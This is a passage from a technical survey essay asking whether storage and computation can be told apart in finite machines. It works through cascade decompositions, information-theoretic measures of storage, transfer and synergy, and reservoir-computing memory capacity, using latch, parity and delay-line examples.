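Their mathematics also makes it harder to say what counts as a store. A single table M that merges all the items gives the same answer, qM, as keeping a list of every key and value, comparing the query with each key, and adding up the values in proportion to the matches. They also describe a proof about an ordinary linear layer, which most people would call a processor. When trained in the usual way, the layer gives the same outputs as its original weights plus a key-value memory of its training inputs and errors.

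### Tape and head

A Turing machine is the standard example of a machine with a separate memory. Its head, a small finite-state machine, moves along a tape and reads or writes one square at a time. The tape is endless in theory but finite in practice. If the tape has ten squares that each hold 0 or 1, and the head has four states, the whole machine has 4 × 10 × 2¹⁰ = 40,960 possible states, and one could write its update as a single table, as with the latch. *Inhibitory-stabilization is sufficient for history-dependent computation in a randomly connected attractor network* makes the same point about all digital computers, which are finite-state machines even though people model them as Turing machines.

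So dividing the state into a "tape" and a "head" is one way of factoring it, which means writing it as a combination of smaller states. Someone given only the big table, with the 40,960 states numbered at random, would not see a tape in it.

The factoring is still useful. The head's rules need just eight entries, one for each pair of head state and symbol. If an engineer adds an eleventh square, these entries stay the same, while the big table grows to 90,112 states. The strongest form of Gallistel and King's distinction is that a machine with a tape can get more memory without getting new rules. We can't see this advantage by looking at a single machine of fixed size, because it depends on how the design would change if the machine grew.

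Alan Turing didn't call the tape memory when he introduced these machines in 1936. Dresner points out in *Turing on Computation, Memory and Behavior* that Turing compared the tape to the paper a person calculates on. In Turing's account, the machine remembers symbols it has read by changing its internal state. This explains why he could justify his definition by saying that human memory is limited, even though the tape is not. Turing therefore put memory in the head, whereas Gallistel and King treat the head as the processor and the tape as memory.

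### Resets, permutations and cascades

Another way of factoring a machine starts from what each input does to the whole set of states. It doesn't depend on an engineer's plan or on the picture of a person with paper.

A reset sends every state to the same state, while a permutation rearranges the states without merging any. Maler and Pnueli explain in *On the Cascaded Decomposition of Automata* that these are opposite extremes. If we don't know what state a machine is in, we will know after a reset, but a permutation tells us nothing more about it. However, if we know the present state and the last input after a permutation, we can work out the previous state.

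In the latch, "write 0" and "write 1" are resets. "Hold" leaves every state unchanged, so it is formally a trivial permutation, which the usual definition of a reset machine allows. In the parity machine, input 1 swaps the two states and input 0 leaves them unchanged, so both inputs are permutations.

The delay line's inputs are neither resets nor permutations. Input 0, for example, sends its eight states to four: 000, 001, 010 and 011. It takes three inputs in a row to bring all eight to the same state. But each cell is a latch that gets a write instruction at every step, either from the input or from the cell to its left. The delay line is therefore a cascade of resets, meaning a chain of reset machines in which each receives the states of earlier machines but not later ones.

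Permutation machines can form cascades too. DeDeo (2011), in *Effective Theories for Circuits and Automata*, joins two parity machines. The first flips at every tick, and the second flips only if the first was at 1. Together they count modulo four, going through 00, 01, 10 and 11 (the second machine's bit is on the left).

In 1965 Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that every finite machine can be built from these parts. *On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades* (Knorozova and Ronca, 2023) uses a version of the theorem in which every finite machine has an equivalent cascade whose parts are either latches or machines based on simple groups. Each input to a group machine permutes its states, and a simple group is one that doesn't break down into smaller groups, much as a prime number doesn't factor into smaller numbers. Machines based on simple groups include counters modulo a prime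 number, such as the parity machine. Others are more complicated, and the smallest of those has 60 states.

"Equivalent" has a precise meaning here. The cascade may have more states than the original, but there must be a translation ψ from its states to the original's, covering all of them. Updating the cascade and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then updating the original:

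ψ(f₁(s, x)) = f₂(ψ(s), x)

where f₁ is the cascade's update rule and f₂ the original's. The theorem also has a second half. If no sequence of inputs ever permutes some of the machine's states in a non-trivial way, latches alone are enough. Such machines are called counter-free.

People have understandable reasons to read this as a division between memory and computation. *The Krohn-Rhodes Logics* (Ronca, 2023) describes the latch as storing one bit, and the other parts as counting or tracking symmetries, for example whether a polygon is back in its first position after several turns and reflections. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction with the names "memory unit" and "counter". There is also only one kind of irreducible reset machine, as DeDeo notes, but there are many kinds of groups. This fits the idea that storing is always the same task, while computing takes many forms.

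### One decomposition in full

A one-bit machine can combine the latch and the parity machine. It stores a bit, s, and accepts four inputs: hold, flip, write 0 and write 1. The aim is to replace it with a cascade of one parity machine and one latch.

Let g be the parity of all the flips so far. It changes on "flip" and ignores every other input, so it is a parity machine. Let r be a latch that can see g. The translation back to the original is

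s = r XOR g

so s is 1 when exactly one of r and g is 1. On "flip", only g changes, which flips s. On "hold", nothing changes. On "write v", the latch is set to v XOR g. The translation then gives (v XOR g) XOR g, which is v, as it should be.

Here is a short run that starts with both bits at 0:

| Step | Input | g | r | s = r XOR g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | write 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
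| 2 | flip | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | write 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | hold | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | flip | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows what the original machine would do, but the latch holds 1 after the first "write 1" and 0 after the second. Its value is encoded, and g is the key. After a long run of random inputs, the latch alone gives practically no information about s. If r is the memory, nobody can read it without the part that supposedly computes.

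The cascade also stores more information about past inputs than the original machine does, and the extra information is in g, the parity part, which people call computation. Writing a 1 to the original machine erases any trace of earlier flips. In the cascade, g still holds the parity of every flip since the start, including those before the last write.

Another version of the theorem wouldn't split this machine. *The Σ-Chain Product* (2026) and Maler and Pnueli state it for cascades of permutation-reset machines, in which each input acts on each part as either a permutation or a reset. The four-input machine already meets this condition, so it counts as a single part. Getting the separate bits g and r requires the stronger version, which separates permutation parts from reset parts.

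### Do resets store and permutations compute?

Researchers describe resets in different ways. *Preservation Theorems for Transducer Outputs* (2026) describes a reset machine as a flip-flop "whose memory records the last reset", while Dehghani (2026), in *Algebraic Emergence of Effective Theories in Canonical Recurrent Motifs*, calls the reset-like parts of a cascade "memory-erasing". Both descriptions are accurate, because writing a new bit destroys the old one. "Hold", rather than a reset, keeps the bit from one write to the next, and so does a counter's input 0, as *Automata Cascades* (2022) also notes.

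If memory means not losing information, permutations are better at it than writes, because the earlier state can always be recovered after a permutation but not after a write.

The two accounts of separate parts disagree about the desert ant's running total of its steps. Subtracting a step undoes adding it, so the total changes by permutations. The algebraic account therefore places the total in the computing part, while Gallistel considers it a prime example of memory. The accounts agree only that the copy of the total the ant makes at the food is memory, since it works like a latch.

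Resets can also compute a great deal. Cascades of resets can recognise exactly the star-free languages. A language is a set of input sequences that a machine accepts, and it is star-free if one can define it from single symbols and the set of all sequences with finitely many uses of "and", "or", "not" and "followed by". "The code 3-1-4 has appeared somewhere" is star-free, and so is "the alarm has gone off and nobody has switched it off since". "The number of 1s is even" is not, so some recurrent networks can latch but cannot track parity.

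A cascade of two latches can add binary numbers of any length. The first latch stores the carry as the digits are added from right to left. If both digits are 1, the carry becomes 1, and if both are 0, it becomes 0. If they differ, it stays the same. These are the latch's instructions "write 1", "write 0" and "hold". The second latch receives the two digits and the old carry and stores the digit of the answer. For 011 plus 001, the carry goes 1, 1, 0 and the digits of the answer come out from right to left as 0, 0, 1, giving 100, or 3 + 1 = 4. So if resets only store, a machine made entirely of storage can add.

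This is possible because the theorem classifies only what the parts of a cascade do with their own states. Any fixed function of the input and the earlier parts' states may determine what each part does. In the adder, such functions compare the digits and work out the answer, and in the four-input machine one of them computes v XOR g. Most people would say the computing happens in these functions, but they have no state, so they are neither resets nor permutations.

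Cascades built only from resets, the parts that people call storage, still differ a lot in what they can compute. *On Cascades of Reset Automata* (Borelli, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) shows that they form hierarchies, in which limiting the number of parts, or the number of states in each part, limits the languages that a cascade can recognise. It also shows how to turn any such cascade into one with only two-state parts, though its length increases quadratically. Applying an operation such as "and", "or" or "not" to languages requires just one more two-state part.

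### What changes when feedback is allowed

The division between latches and groups also depends on the rule that no part of a cascade may take input from a later part. Knorozova and Ronca derive from a theorem by Letichevsky that, without this rule, every finite machine has an equivalent network made only of latches.

Two latches, a and b, are enough to build a parity machine. Both start at 0. When the input is 0, both keep their values. When the input is 1, each takes the opposite of the other's previous value. The inputs 1, 1, 0, 1 then take the pair from 00 through 11, 00, 00 and 11, and either bit gives the parity. The counting comes from the loop between the latches, since neither is a counter on its own.

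A delay line can turn into a counter in the same way. DeDeo takes one with two cells and feeds back the XOR of their contents as the next input. If it starts at 01, with the newer bit on the right this time, it goes to 11, then 10, and back to 01. It now counts modulo three, though the delay line alone has no non-trivial permutations.

Gates without memory can store a bit when wired in a loop, as the earlier example of a latch made from two NOR gates showed, and latches wired in a loop can count. Krohn and Rhodes's division into separate parts therefore depends on forbidding loops between parts, and most brains and recurrent networks have such loops. One can still translate such a system into a cascade, but the cascade's parts need not be parts of the system. Maler and Pnueli's translation method can produce a cascade exponentially larger than the original machine, and they prove that for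 some machines this growth is unavoidable.

### More than one way to split the same machine

Even with feedback ruled out, one machine can have several decompositions. The four-input machine has another one, with three bits. Keep g as before. Add one latch, w, that stores the last value written, and another, q, that copies g at each write. Then

s = w XOR q XOR g

In the first decomposition, the latch holds a coded value that is unreadable on its own. In this one, w holds the last written value in plain form, and q holds the key's setting when that value was written. Both cascades use only latches and a parity machine and reproduce the original exactly, but the memory contains different things in each.

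The general proof allows the same freedom of choice. Maler and Pnueli note that a standard version leaves open how to group the machine's states at certain stages. Samuel Eilenberg's later version, the holonomy decomposition, makes the procedure repeatable by adopting one of several possible conventions for these choices.

Some results are the same in every decomposition. No cascade of latches, whatever its length or arrangement, can replace the parity machine. Whether a machine is counter-free is therefore a definite, checkable fact about its update table, so the distinction between counter-free machines and others is well-defined. But it isn't clear that this is the distinction between storing and computing, because counter-free machines can add and parity machines keep a trace of every input.

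Dehghani has applied the method to simple models of two common brain circuits. In the first, two groups of neurons compete while a shared inhibitory unit suppresses both. Each of the three is either on or off, which gives eight states. There are four possible inputs, and any one of them, if it continues, brings the circuit to rest, so none looks like a counter. But balanced input followed by input to the first group leaves only two possible states. The first group has won in both, and they differ only in whether the inhibitory unit is on. Each repetition of this pair of inputs then swaps the two states. The circuit therefore contains something like a parity machine, which appears only when inputs change and only after the circuit has discarded most of its other information.

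In the second circuit, units scale their responses according to the total activity around them. Dehghani let the winner of the competition set the level of this scaling. The combined model had 57 sets of states that some sequence of inputs permutes, and in 35 of them both circuits changed together. When the two circuits ran side by side, unconnected, they changed together in none of the 34 such sets. These results are exact, but they come from small models rather than brain recordings. If real circuits behave similarly, a search for the permutation part of the combined system in either circuit alone will often fail, because that part belongs to the two circuits together.

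## The view that storage and processing are measurable quantities of information

When a circuit can count only while connected to another, it is hard to say which part stores and which part computes. One way to avoid this problem is to measure information in bits instead of classifying parts. At each step, a variable may keep information from its own past, receive information from elsewhere, and combine the two. Information theory offers a measure of each, which researchers can estimate from recordings of the running system without knowing its wiring.

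### Langton's three operations

In 1990 Christopher Langton asked under what conditions a physical system can compute. He said it would have to be able to store, transmit and modify information. In this scheme storage is part of computation, and the usual contrast between memory and computation corresponds most closely to the contrast between storage and modification.

Langton studied cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all update by the same rule. At each step, a cell's new state depends on its own present state and those of its neighbours. Some rules produce small patterns that stand out from a regular background, such as blinkers, which repeat in place, and gliders, which repeat while moving. As Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya (2008) recount in *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation*, Langton suggested that blinkers store information,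 moving patterns transmit it, and collisions between patterns modify it. He also thought that ordered automata store information well but transmit little, and that chaotic ones transmit it so freely that none of it lasts. He therefore expected complex computation to happen at the border between order and chaos.

To find this border, Langton described each rule by a number, λ. For cells with two states, λ is the fraction of entries in the rule's table that produce a 1. Norman Packard then tested the idea by evolving rules for a majority task, in which every cell should end up in whichever state, 0 or 1, most of them started in. The evolved rules clustered near the values of λ where chaos begins.

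Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber (1993), in *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, ran an experiment similar to Packard's but got a very different result. Packard's rules had peaked at about λ = 0.23 and 0.83, but theirs peaked at 0.43 and 0.57. Only 5 of their 3,000 final rules fell in the regions that held about two thirds of Packard's. The best λ depends on the task. They explained that a good rule for the majority task should have λ near one half, because the task treats 0s and 1s alike and a rule that favours one of them will misjudge some starting patterns.

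They did not refute the idea that complex computation occurs near a transition to chaos, but they identified a problem with any attempt to find computation by counting bits. Langton had relied on statistics such as the entropy of one cell and the mutual information between two cells, and these may be unrelated to the mechanisms that perform useful computation.

### Formulas for storage and transfer

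Lizier and his coauthors turned Langton's three operations into quantities measurable for a single variable. They do not claim to measure how much a system computes overall or to identify what it computes.

Active information storage is the amount that a variable's own past says about its next value:

A = I(past of X; next X)

The past here means the last k values, with k as large as the data allow. Transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, is what a source Y adds to this:

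T = I(Y; next X | past of X)

The bar means that we already know X's past, so we attribute information to that past first and only the remainder to the source.

If the past and the source together fix the next value, the two amounts add up to its entropy:

A + T = H(next X)

This is true of all three small machines, with the input as the source. Storage and transfer can't vary separately in such a machine unless the entropy of its state changes too. One test of a useful distinction was that storing and computing should be able to vary separately, so transfer is a poor measure of computation.

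Suppose each input to the parity machine is a fair coin flip. The machine's next state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever its earlier states were, so A is 0. Given the present state, the input determines the next one, so T is 1 bit.

Suppose the latch's input is "hold" half the time and each of the two writes a quarter of the time. The state then stays the same on three steps out of four, because half of the writes repeat the value already there. Knowing the present state leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the next one, so the latch has 0.19 bits of storage and 0.81 bits of transfer.

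In the delay line with fair inputs, the value the second cell takes from the first is unrelated to anything the second cell held before, so its storage is 0 bits and it receives 1 bit from the first. The third cell likewise receives 1 bit from the second. But if we treat the whole register as one variable with eight states, two of the three bits in each new state were already in the old one.

| Variable | Active storage (bits) | Transfer (bits) |
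|---|---|---|
| Parity machine | 0 | 1 |
| Latch | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Delay line, second or third cell | 0 | 1 |
| Delay line, whole register | 2 | 1 |

The parity machine carries one bit forward at every step, but the formula gives 0 because it measures only how much the machine's past helps us predict its next state before we see the input.

The split between storage and transfer also changes with the inputs, even though the machine's update table stays the same. If only one input in ten is a 1, the parity machine usually keeps its state, and it has 0.53 bits of storage and 0.47 of transfer. If a quarter of the inputs are 1s, it has 0.19 and 0.81, the same as the latch. Its state then flips at random as often as the latch's, so someone who recorded only the states could not tell the two machines apart.

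The amount of storage we measure in the delay line also depends on the level of description. It is zero if we examine the second or third cell and two bits if we examine the whole register. The measures are still objective, because everyone who chooses the same variables and input statistics will get the same numbers. But those numbers depend on the machine's setting and the level of description as well as on its update rule.

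### Synergy as a measure of modification

Synergy is information that two sources give only when taken together. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it. A reader needs both letters to learn the message. Likewise, in the parity machine, neither the old state nor the input alone gives any information about the new state, but together they determine it, so the machine has 1 bit of synergy.

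Early attempts to measure Langton's third operation, modification, did not use synergy directly. *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* uses "separable information", which adds a variable's storage to the transfer from each of its sources, taken separately. If the total is negative, looking at the sources separately is misleading, which suggests that they interact. But the sum counts some information twice and misses some interactions.

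Lizier, Flecker and Williams (2013), in *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification*, therefore proposed defining modified information as all the information about the next value that no single source supplies. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) also favours this definition over the earlier sum. The definition fits the natural guess that the parity machine computes, because it counts the machine's whole bit as modified and none of it as stored.

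The same bit also counts as transferred. Lizier, Flecker and Williams intend this, because they regard modification as the part of transfer that depends on what was already there. On this view, Langton's three operations don't divide the information into separate shares.

### Blinkers, gliders and collisions

Cellular automata were a good test of these measures because Langton had already said where each operation should occur. Lizier and his coauthors used automata in which each cell had two states and one neighbour on each side. They started 10,000 cells in random states, followed them for 600 steps, and usually treated a cell's last 16 values as its past.

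They also calculated storage and transfer at each cell and step, not just on average. The local value of storage is

a = log₂ [p(next value | past) / p(next value)]

Local storage is positive if the past made the actual next value more likely and negative if it made that value less likely. Local transfer works the same way, but it measures what the source adds to the prediction from the past.

Storage was high in the regular background and in the blinkers, where a cell's past predicts its next value well. It became negative when a glider arrived. At one point in the automaton rule 54, the cell's past gave its actual next value a probability of 0.25, compared with 0.52 overall. Storage there was about −1.1 bits, because the cell had been part of the background and its past predicted more of the same. Taking into account its left neighbour, which was already part of the glider, raised the probability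 to 1, a transfer of 2 bits in the glider's direction of motion. The right neighbour was still part of the background and would have been misleading.

Where two gliders collided, the neighbours' contributions no longer offset the misleading past. One step after an apparent collision, storage was −3.0 bits and each neighbour contributed about 0.9 bits, so separable information was about −1.2 bits. The strongest negative values gathered around collisions, as Langton's account predicts, but weaker negative values also appeared at every second step along the gliders afterwards. Lizier and his coauthors interpret these weaker values as the system computing that no further collision has happened, but they might equally suggest that the measure detects more than modification.

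The method also worked on an automaton that other researchers had evolved to perform the majority task, which it did correctly more than 70 per cent of the time. Blinkers and uniform regions stored information about which value was common locally, gliders carried this information, and collisions resolved conflicts in it. Here the measures agree with an independent account of what the system is doing, which partly answers the worry that such statistics have nothing to do with useful computing.

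A blinker's information need not stay inside one cell. In rule 54, the centre of a blinker can repeat the sequence 0, 0, 0, 1. A two-state cell on its own can't repeat a pattern longer than two steps, so the neighbours must hold some of the information about where the cell is in the sequence. Information about a cell's past can therefore pass through other cells and come back. Active storage includes this information, even though the cell does not hold it all the time.

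A large amount of information transfer doesn't guarantee organised computation. Rule 22 transfers an average of 0.19 bits to the right per step, but a map of its local transfer values shows no clear structure. Rule 110, which can in principle carry out any computation, transfers an average of 0.07 bits.

Lizier, Flecker and Williams used synergy to measure modified information and found 0.55 to 0.81 bits in three chaotic rules and about 0.3 bits in rules 54 and 110. These figures depend heavily on how much of the past the observer includes. With only one past value instead of 16, the figures for rules 54 and 110 rose to 0.86 and 0.90 bits, because information that would have counted as storage with a longer past now seemed to come from interactions. Their redundancy measure also could not give a satisfactory value for each cell at each step. Their synergy results therefore don't confirm that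 modification is concentrated in collisions.

### Is the storage in the system or in its input?

An automaton of this kind runs on its own, while the parity machine and most neural networks receive inputs from outside. Obst, Boedecker and colleagues (2013), in *On active information storage in input-driven systems*, show why this difference matters with a unit that passes on its input and stores nothing. If the input repeats its last value 70 per cent of the time, the unit's past helps to predict its next value, so the measure gives it about 0.12 bits of active storage, even though the regularity is entirely in the input.

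Their second example is the parity machine. They think its storage should be 1 bit, since its next state depends on its last one, but the formula gives 0 when the inputs are fair and independent. Using a longer history doesn't correct this, though they expect it to. The past states can be used to recover the past inputs but give no information about the next input, so storage stays at 0 however far back we look.

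They propose a version that takes the current input as known:

A_U = I(past of X; next X | input)

This gives 0 for the unit that passes on its input and 1 bit for the parity machine, whether the inputs are independent or tend to repeat. For the latch it gives 0.5 bits with the earlier input probabilities, because the old state matters only when the input is "hold", which happens on half of the steps. For the whole delay line it still gives 2 bits.

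After the correction, the parity machine is a better store than the latch. This agrees with the earlier bit-flipping test, in which the error lasted longest in the parity machine, but it contradicts the natural guess that the latch is the one that stores.

The correction is a sensible way to determine whether a system uses its previous state. But the parity machine's 1 bit of corrected storage is the same bit that Lizier, Flecker and Williams count as modified. Transfer and corrected storage both include all the synergy, which is the information that the past and the input provide only in combination. The disagreement is over whether to call this information storage, transfer or modification, and more accurate measurement won't settle that.

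### No agreed way to divide the information

The obvious next step is to separate the synergy from everything else. Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed a method in 2010, which they called partial information decomposition. With two sources, such as a machine's past and its input, it divides what they say about the next state into four amounts. Some is redundant, meaning that either source supplies it. Some is unique to the past, some is unique to the input, and the rest is synergy. Ordinary information theory gives three equations:

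I(past; next) = redundant + unique to past

I(input; next) = redundant + unique to input

I(past and input; next) = redundant + unique to past + unique to input + synergy

There are four unknowns, so we need another rule, usually a definition of redundancy. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on which is best.

The choice makes no difference for the parity machine if none of the four amounts can be negative. Its past and its input each give 0 bits alone, so the redundant and unique amounts must all be zero and the synergy must be 1 bit.

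The latch is less clear. Its past gives 0.19 bits about the next state, its input gives 0.5, and together they give 1. Synergy is therefore 0.31 bits plus the redundancy, which can be anything from 0 to 0.19 depending on how we define it. Redundancy is 0 if we assume that independent sources can't share information. Williams and Beer's original measure instead uses the smallest amount of information that any source gives about each outcome, which makes redundancy 0.19 and synergy 0.5.

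For the whole delay line, their measure gives 1 bit of synergy. One would expect none, because the past gives 2 bits, the input gives 1, and together they give 3. The synergy appears because the measure takes the smaller amount, 1 bit, as the redundancy, and the equations then require an equal amount of synergy. If synergy measures modification, the delay line modifies 1 bit, even though it only moves bits along.

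Critics raised the same problem soon after the original proposal, using two fair coins and a target that copies both. The coins are independent, but the measure assigns them one bit of shared information about the target. Liardi and colleagues attribute the disagreement about this case to two ways of describing the target. Someone who sees it as two separate bits expects no redundancy between independent sources. But it can also be described as a single variable with four values, A, B, C and D, which hides the two bits. An information measure that ignores labels must give the same result for both descriptions.

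A better measure can't solve all of these problems. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) proves that no decomposition of information into redundant, unique and synergistic parts can have all three of these properties of ordinary mutual information: the amounts are never negative, relabelling the values doesn't change them, and the information about a two-part target equals the information about the first part plus the information about the second once the first is known. The proof needs only weak versions of the first two properties.

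The amount of modification in the latch is therefore not a definite number until someone chooses a decomposition rule, and the data don't determine which one. Researchers can still choose a measure that suits a particular question. Storage and transfer as defined above are unaffected, because their formulas need no decomposition.

### Integrated information decomposition

Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, argue that partial information decomposition also leaves out where information goes. It can show that information was unique to one part of a system, but not whether that information later stays there, moves to another part or ends up in both. For a system with two parts, they therefore classify information by its form before and after a step, with four possible forms at each time and so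 16 combinations.

Information counts as stored if its form stays the same, meaning that it remains unique to the same part, redundant, or available only from both parts together. It counts as transferred if it was unique to one part and becomes unique to the other. The remaining combinations include copying, erasing duplicates, and changes between information available only from both parts together and information available from individual parts.

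Active storage and transfer entropy each mix four of the 16 combinations, one of which they share. If a cell keeps its bit and also passes a copy to its neighbour, active storage counts the bit as stored and transfer entropy counts it as transferred. This overlap could make two measurements of the same event look like a link between two different operations.

Mediano and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,053 datasets from biology, physics, society and simulations. In each dataset, they measured the correlation between storage and transfer across the variables. The average correlation was 0.17, but it fell to almost exactly 0 after they removed the contribution of copied information. The average link therefore seems to come largely from counting the same information as both storage and transfer. Many individual systems still had positive or negative correlations, so storage and transfer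 can also be related for other reasons.

One of their small examples is equivalent to the first two cells of the delay line, and they classify its one bit as transferred. Another is the parity machine with its input treated as the second part of the system. One bit is at first available only from the state and the input together, and ends up in the state alone. They call this "downward causation" rather than storage or transfer, because a property of the whole determines the future of a part. That describes how the bit is processed, but not whether the machine has memory.

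The latch shows a weakness that the new method inherits from the old one: its results depend on how we define redundancy. Mediano and colleagues mainly define it as the smaller of the amounts of information that the sources provide alone. For the latch and its input, this is 0.19 bits, which is all the information the old state provides about the new one. All of that information then counts as duplicated before the step and as belonging to the latch alone afterwards. The method classifies this as erasure, so it assigns the latch no storage. If we instead set the redundancy between independent sources to zero, the same 0.19 bits count as storage.

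Mediano and colleagues compare choosing a redundancy rule to choosing a prior in Bayesian statistics, and they recommend checking results with more than one rule. Their main findings on real data held under a second rule. The rule they prefer agrees with many others for Gaussian variables, but the latch's bits are not Gaussian. The overlap between active storage and transfer entropy doesn't depend on the rule, because it follows from how the 16 combinations fit together. Their case against treating the two older measures as independent is therefore better supported than any particular figure for how much a system stores.

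Their third small example has two cells that take new random values at every step, except that the number of 1s always stays odd or always stays even. The cells' past values don't help predict either cell's next value, so active storage and transfer entropy are both 0, but the pair preserves one bit indefinitely. Integrated information decomposition counts this bit as storage, in the form of persistent synergy. We can get the same result with ordinary active storage by describing the system differently. If we keep the first cell and replace the second with a variable for whether the two cells match, the new variable never changes. Its active storage is 1 bit if both of its values are equally likely at the start.

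## Memory capacity and nonlinear capacity in continuous systems

The probabilities used in these information measures are hard to estimate for a network with hundreds of continuously varying units, so researchers often use regression instead. They drive the system with a random signal and test how well a weighted sum of its state variables reproduces the signal's past values, or some function of them. They count reproducing the past values themselves as memory and reproducing nonlinear functions of them as computation.

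This method comes from reservoir computing, in which engineers feed a signal into a fixed system, such as a random recurrent network or an optical circuit, and train only the readout.

### Jaeger's memory capacity

In 2002 Herbert Jaeger asked how well the present state reproduces the input from k steps ago. For each delay k, one finds the weights w that bring the sum w·s(t) as close as possible to x(t−k). The memory capacity at that delay is

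M(k) = 1 − (smallest mean squared error) / (variance of the input)

The memory capacity at a given delay is 1 if the readout perfectly recovers the input from that far back, and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. The total memory capacity is the sum over all delays. Jaeger proved that if the inputs are independent of one another, the total can't exceed N, the number of state variables.

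The three-cell delay line scores 1 at delays 0, 1 and 2 and 0 at longer delays, for a total of 3. The running average from the discussion of brain timescales has one variable, so its total can't exceed 1. With ρ = 0.9, it scores 0.19 at delay 0, 0.15 at delay 1, 0.12 at delay 2 and so on, and these scores add up to exactly 1. Its state retains information about older inputs than the delay line's does, but no single input can be recovered from it well.

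Researchers disagree about whether to count delay 0. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega include it in *Memory of recurrent networks* (2023) and note that others don't. Counting delay 0 gives a memory capacity of 1 to a unit that copies the present input and retains nothing else. If memory means information that the present input does not supply, delay 0 should be left out, and the delay line has a capacity of 2. The capacities below include delay 0 unless stated otherwise, because the more general theory does.

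### Capacity for functions of the past

In 2012 Joni Dambre, David Verstraeten, Benjamin Schrauwen and Serge Massar extended Jaeger's idea to any target z that is a function of past inputs:

C[z] = 1 − min mean[(z − w·s)²] / mean[z²]

The minimum is again over the weights w. If z is x(t−3), this is Jaeger's measure. If z is x(t−2)·x(t−3), a high score shows that the system has kept the two inputs and multiplied them, because a weighted sum can't multiply them.

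They then add up the scores for many targets that are uncorrelated with one another. A target that is a single past input has degree one, while a product of two inputs, or the square of one, has degree two. *OpenPRC* (2026) notes that the degree-one total is Jaeger's memory capacity. The higher-degree totals measure computation on the inputs, though most of their targets also require memory.

The sum of C[z] over all targets can't exceed N, the number of linearly independent state variables, meaning those that are not weighted sums of the others. The targets can be pictured as perpendicular directions in a space with very many dimensions. The state variables span an N-dimensional subspace, and C[z] is the squared length of the projection of a target of length 1 onto it. Because the targets are perpendicular, these squared lengths add up to at most N.

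The sum reaches N if the family of targets is complete and the system has fading memory. Fading memory here means that functions of enough recent inputs can approximate every state variable as closely as desired. All such systems with the same number of independent variables have the same total capacity, which Dambre and colleagues called startling, and differ only in which functions they compute.

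### Scores for the small machines

If each input is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the complete family consists of all products of different past inputs. Squares are unnecessary because they always equal 1. The parity machine's update becomes s(t) = s(t−1)·x(t), where an input of −1 flips the state.

The latch has three inputs, so it needs a different code. Let "hold" be 0 and the two writes be −1 and +1. Suppose half of the inputs are "hold" and the two writes are equally likely.

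| Observed variables | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Higher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay line, three cells | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Delay line, only the product of its cells | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Latch | 0.67 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Parity machine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The delay line counts as pure memory, as most people would expect. Its product, the parity of the last three inputs, counts as pure computation. The latch gets a third of its score from computation, because its value depends on whether later inputs were writes, and a weighted sum of past inputs can't express that condition.

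If nine inputs in ten are "hold", the latch keeps each bit for much longer, but its degree-one score drops from 0.67 to 0.53. If the score leaves out delay 0, the present input, it rises from 0.17 to 0.43 instead. Whether a latch counts as remembering more when it holds bits for longer therefore depends on whether the score includes the present input.

The parity machine scores zero on every target. Its state is the product of all the inputs since the start, and any product of a limited number of recent inputs leaves out older ones that are equally likely to make the state +1 or −1. A machine that stored the parity of only the last 3 inputs would score 1 at degree three, and one that stored the parity of the last 100 would score 1 at degree 100. The parity machine holds a bit that depends on every input, so a total score of zero can't mean that a system neither stores nor computes.

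### What counts as fading memory

The parity machine scores zero because it lacks fading memory, which researchers define in several ways. In *Differentiable reservoir computing*, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2019) distinguish it from the echo state property and complain that people use the two terms interchangeably. In their definition, a system has fading memory if inputs that are similar in the recent past lead to similar outputs, however different they were long ago. It has the echo state property if each infinite input sequence allows only one output sequence. The parity machine also lacks the echo state property, because every input sequence allows two histories of its state, which are opposite at every step.

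The latch is a less clear case, because it forgets its starting state only once a write arrives. Manjunath (2020) argues in *Stability and Memory-loss go Hand-in-Hand* that whether a system forgets its starting state depends on the input as well as the system, and that most of the literature neglects this. The latch passes the test used by Dambre and colleagues because that test averages over random inputs, in which a long run without writes is very unlikely.

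*Data re-uploading in Quantum Reservoir Computing* (2026) instead defines a system as having fading memory if its memory capacity at delay d goes to zero as d grows. The parity machine meets this definition because its memory capacity is zero at every delay. The definition therefore doesn't exclude systems that depend on old inputs only in combination.

### The trade-off between memory and nonlinearity

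Dambre and colleagues tested their theory on simulations of three systems: the logistic map, a one-variable equation known for producing chaos; a random recurrent network with 50 units; and a pair of chemicals that react and diffuse across a surface, observed at 25 points. The inputs were random numbers between −1 and 1, each run lasted a million steps, and the targets were polynomials of degree up to nine.

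With weak inputs, the total capacity of the logistic map and the network stayed close to N until the point where the system would become unstable without input, then fell sharply. With stronger inputs, the decline began earlier but was more gradual.

Stronger inputs also made these two systems more nonlinear, as did applying each input for longer in the chemical system. In all three systems, the degree-one share of the capacity fell as the average degree rose. The network had almost no capacity at even degrees, because flipping the sign of a unit's input flips the sign of its output. Dambre and colleagues concluded that nonlinear networks transform information about the past rather than lose it.

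Much of the trade-off they call fundamental is arithmetic. If the total capacity is always N, a gain at higher degrees has to come from degree one. Similarly, active information storage had to fall when transfer rose unless the entropy of the state changed. When the number of variables is fixed and the total capacity is at its maximum, memory and computation in this sense can't vary independently.

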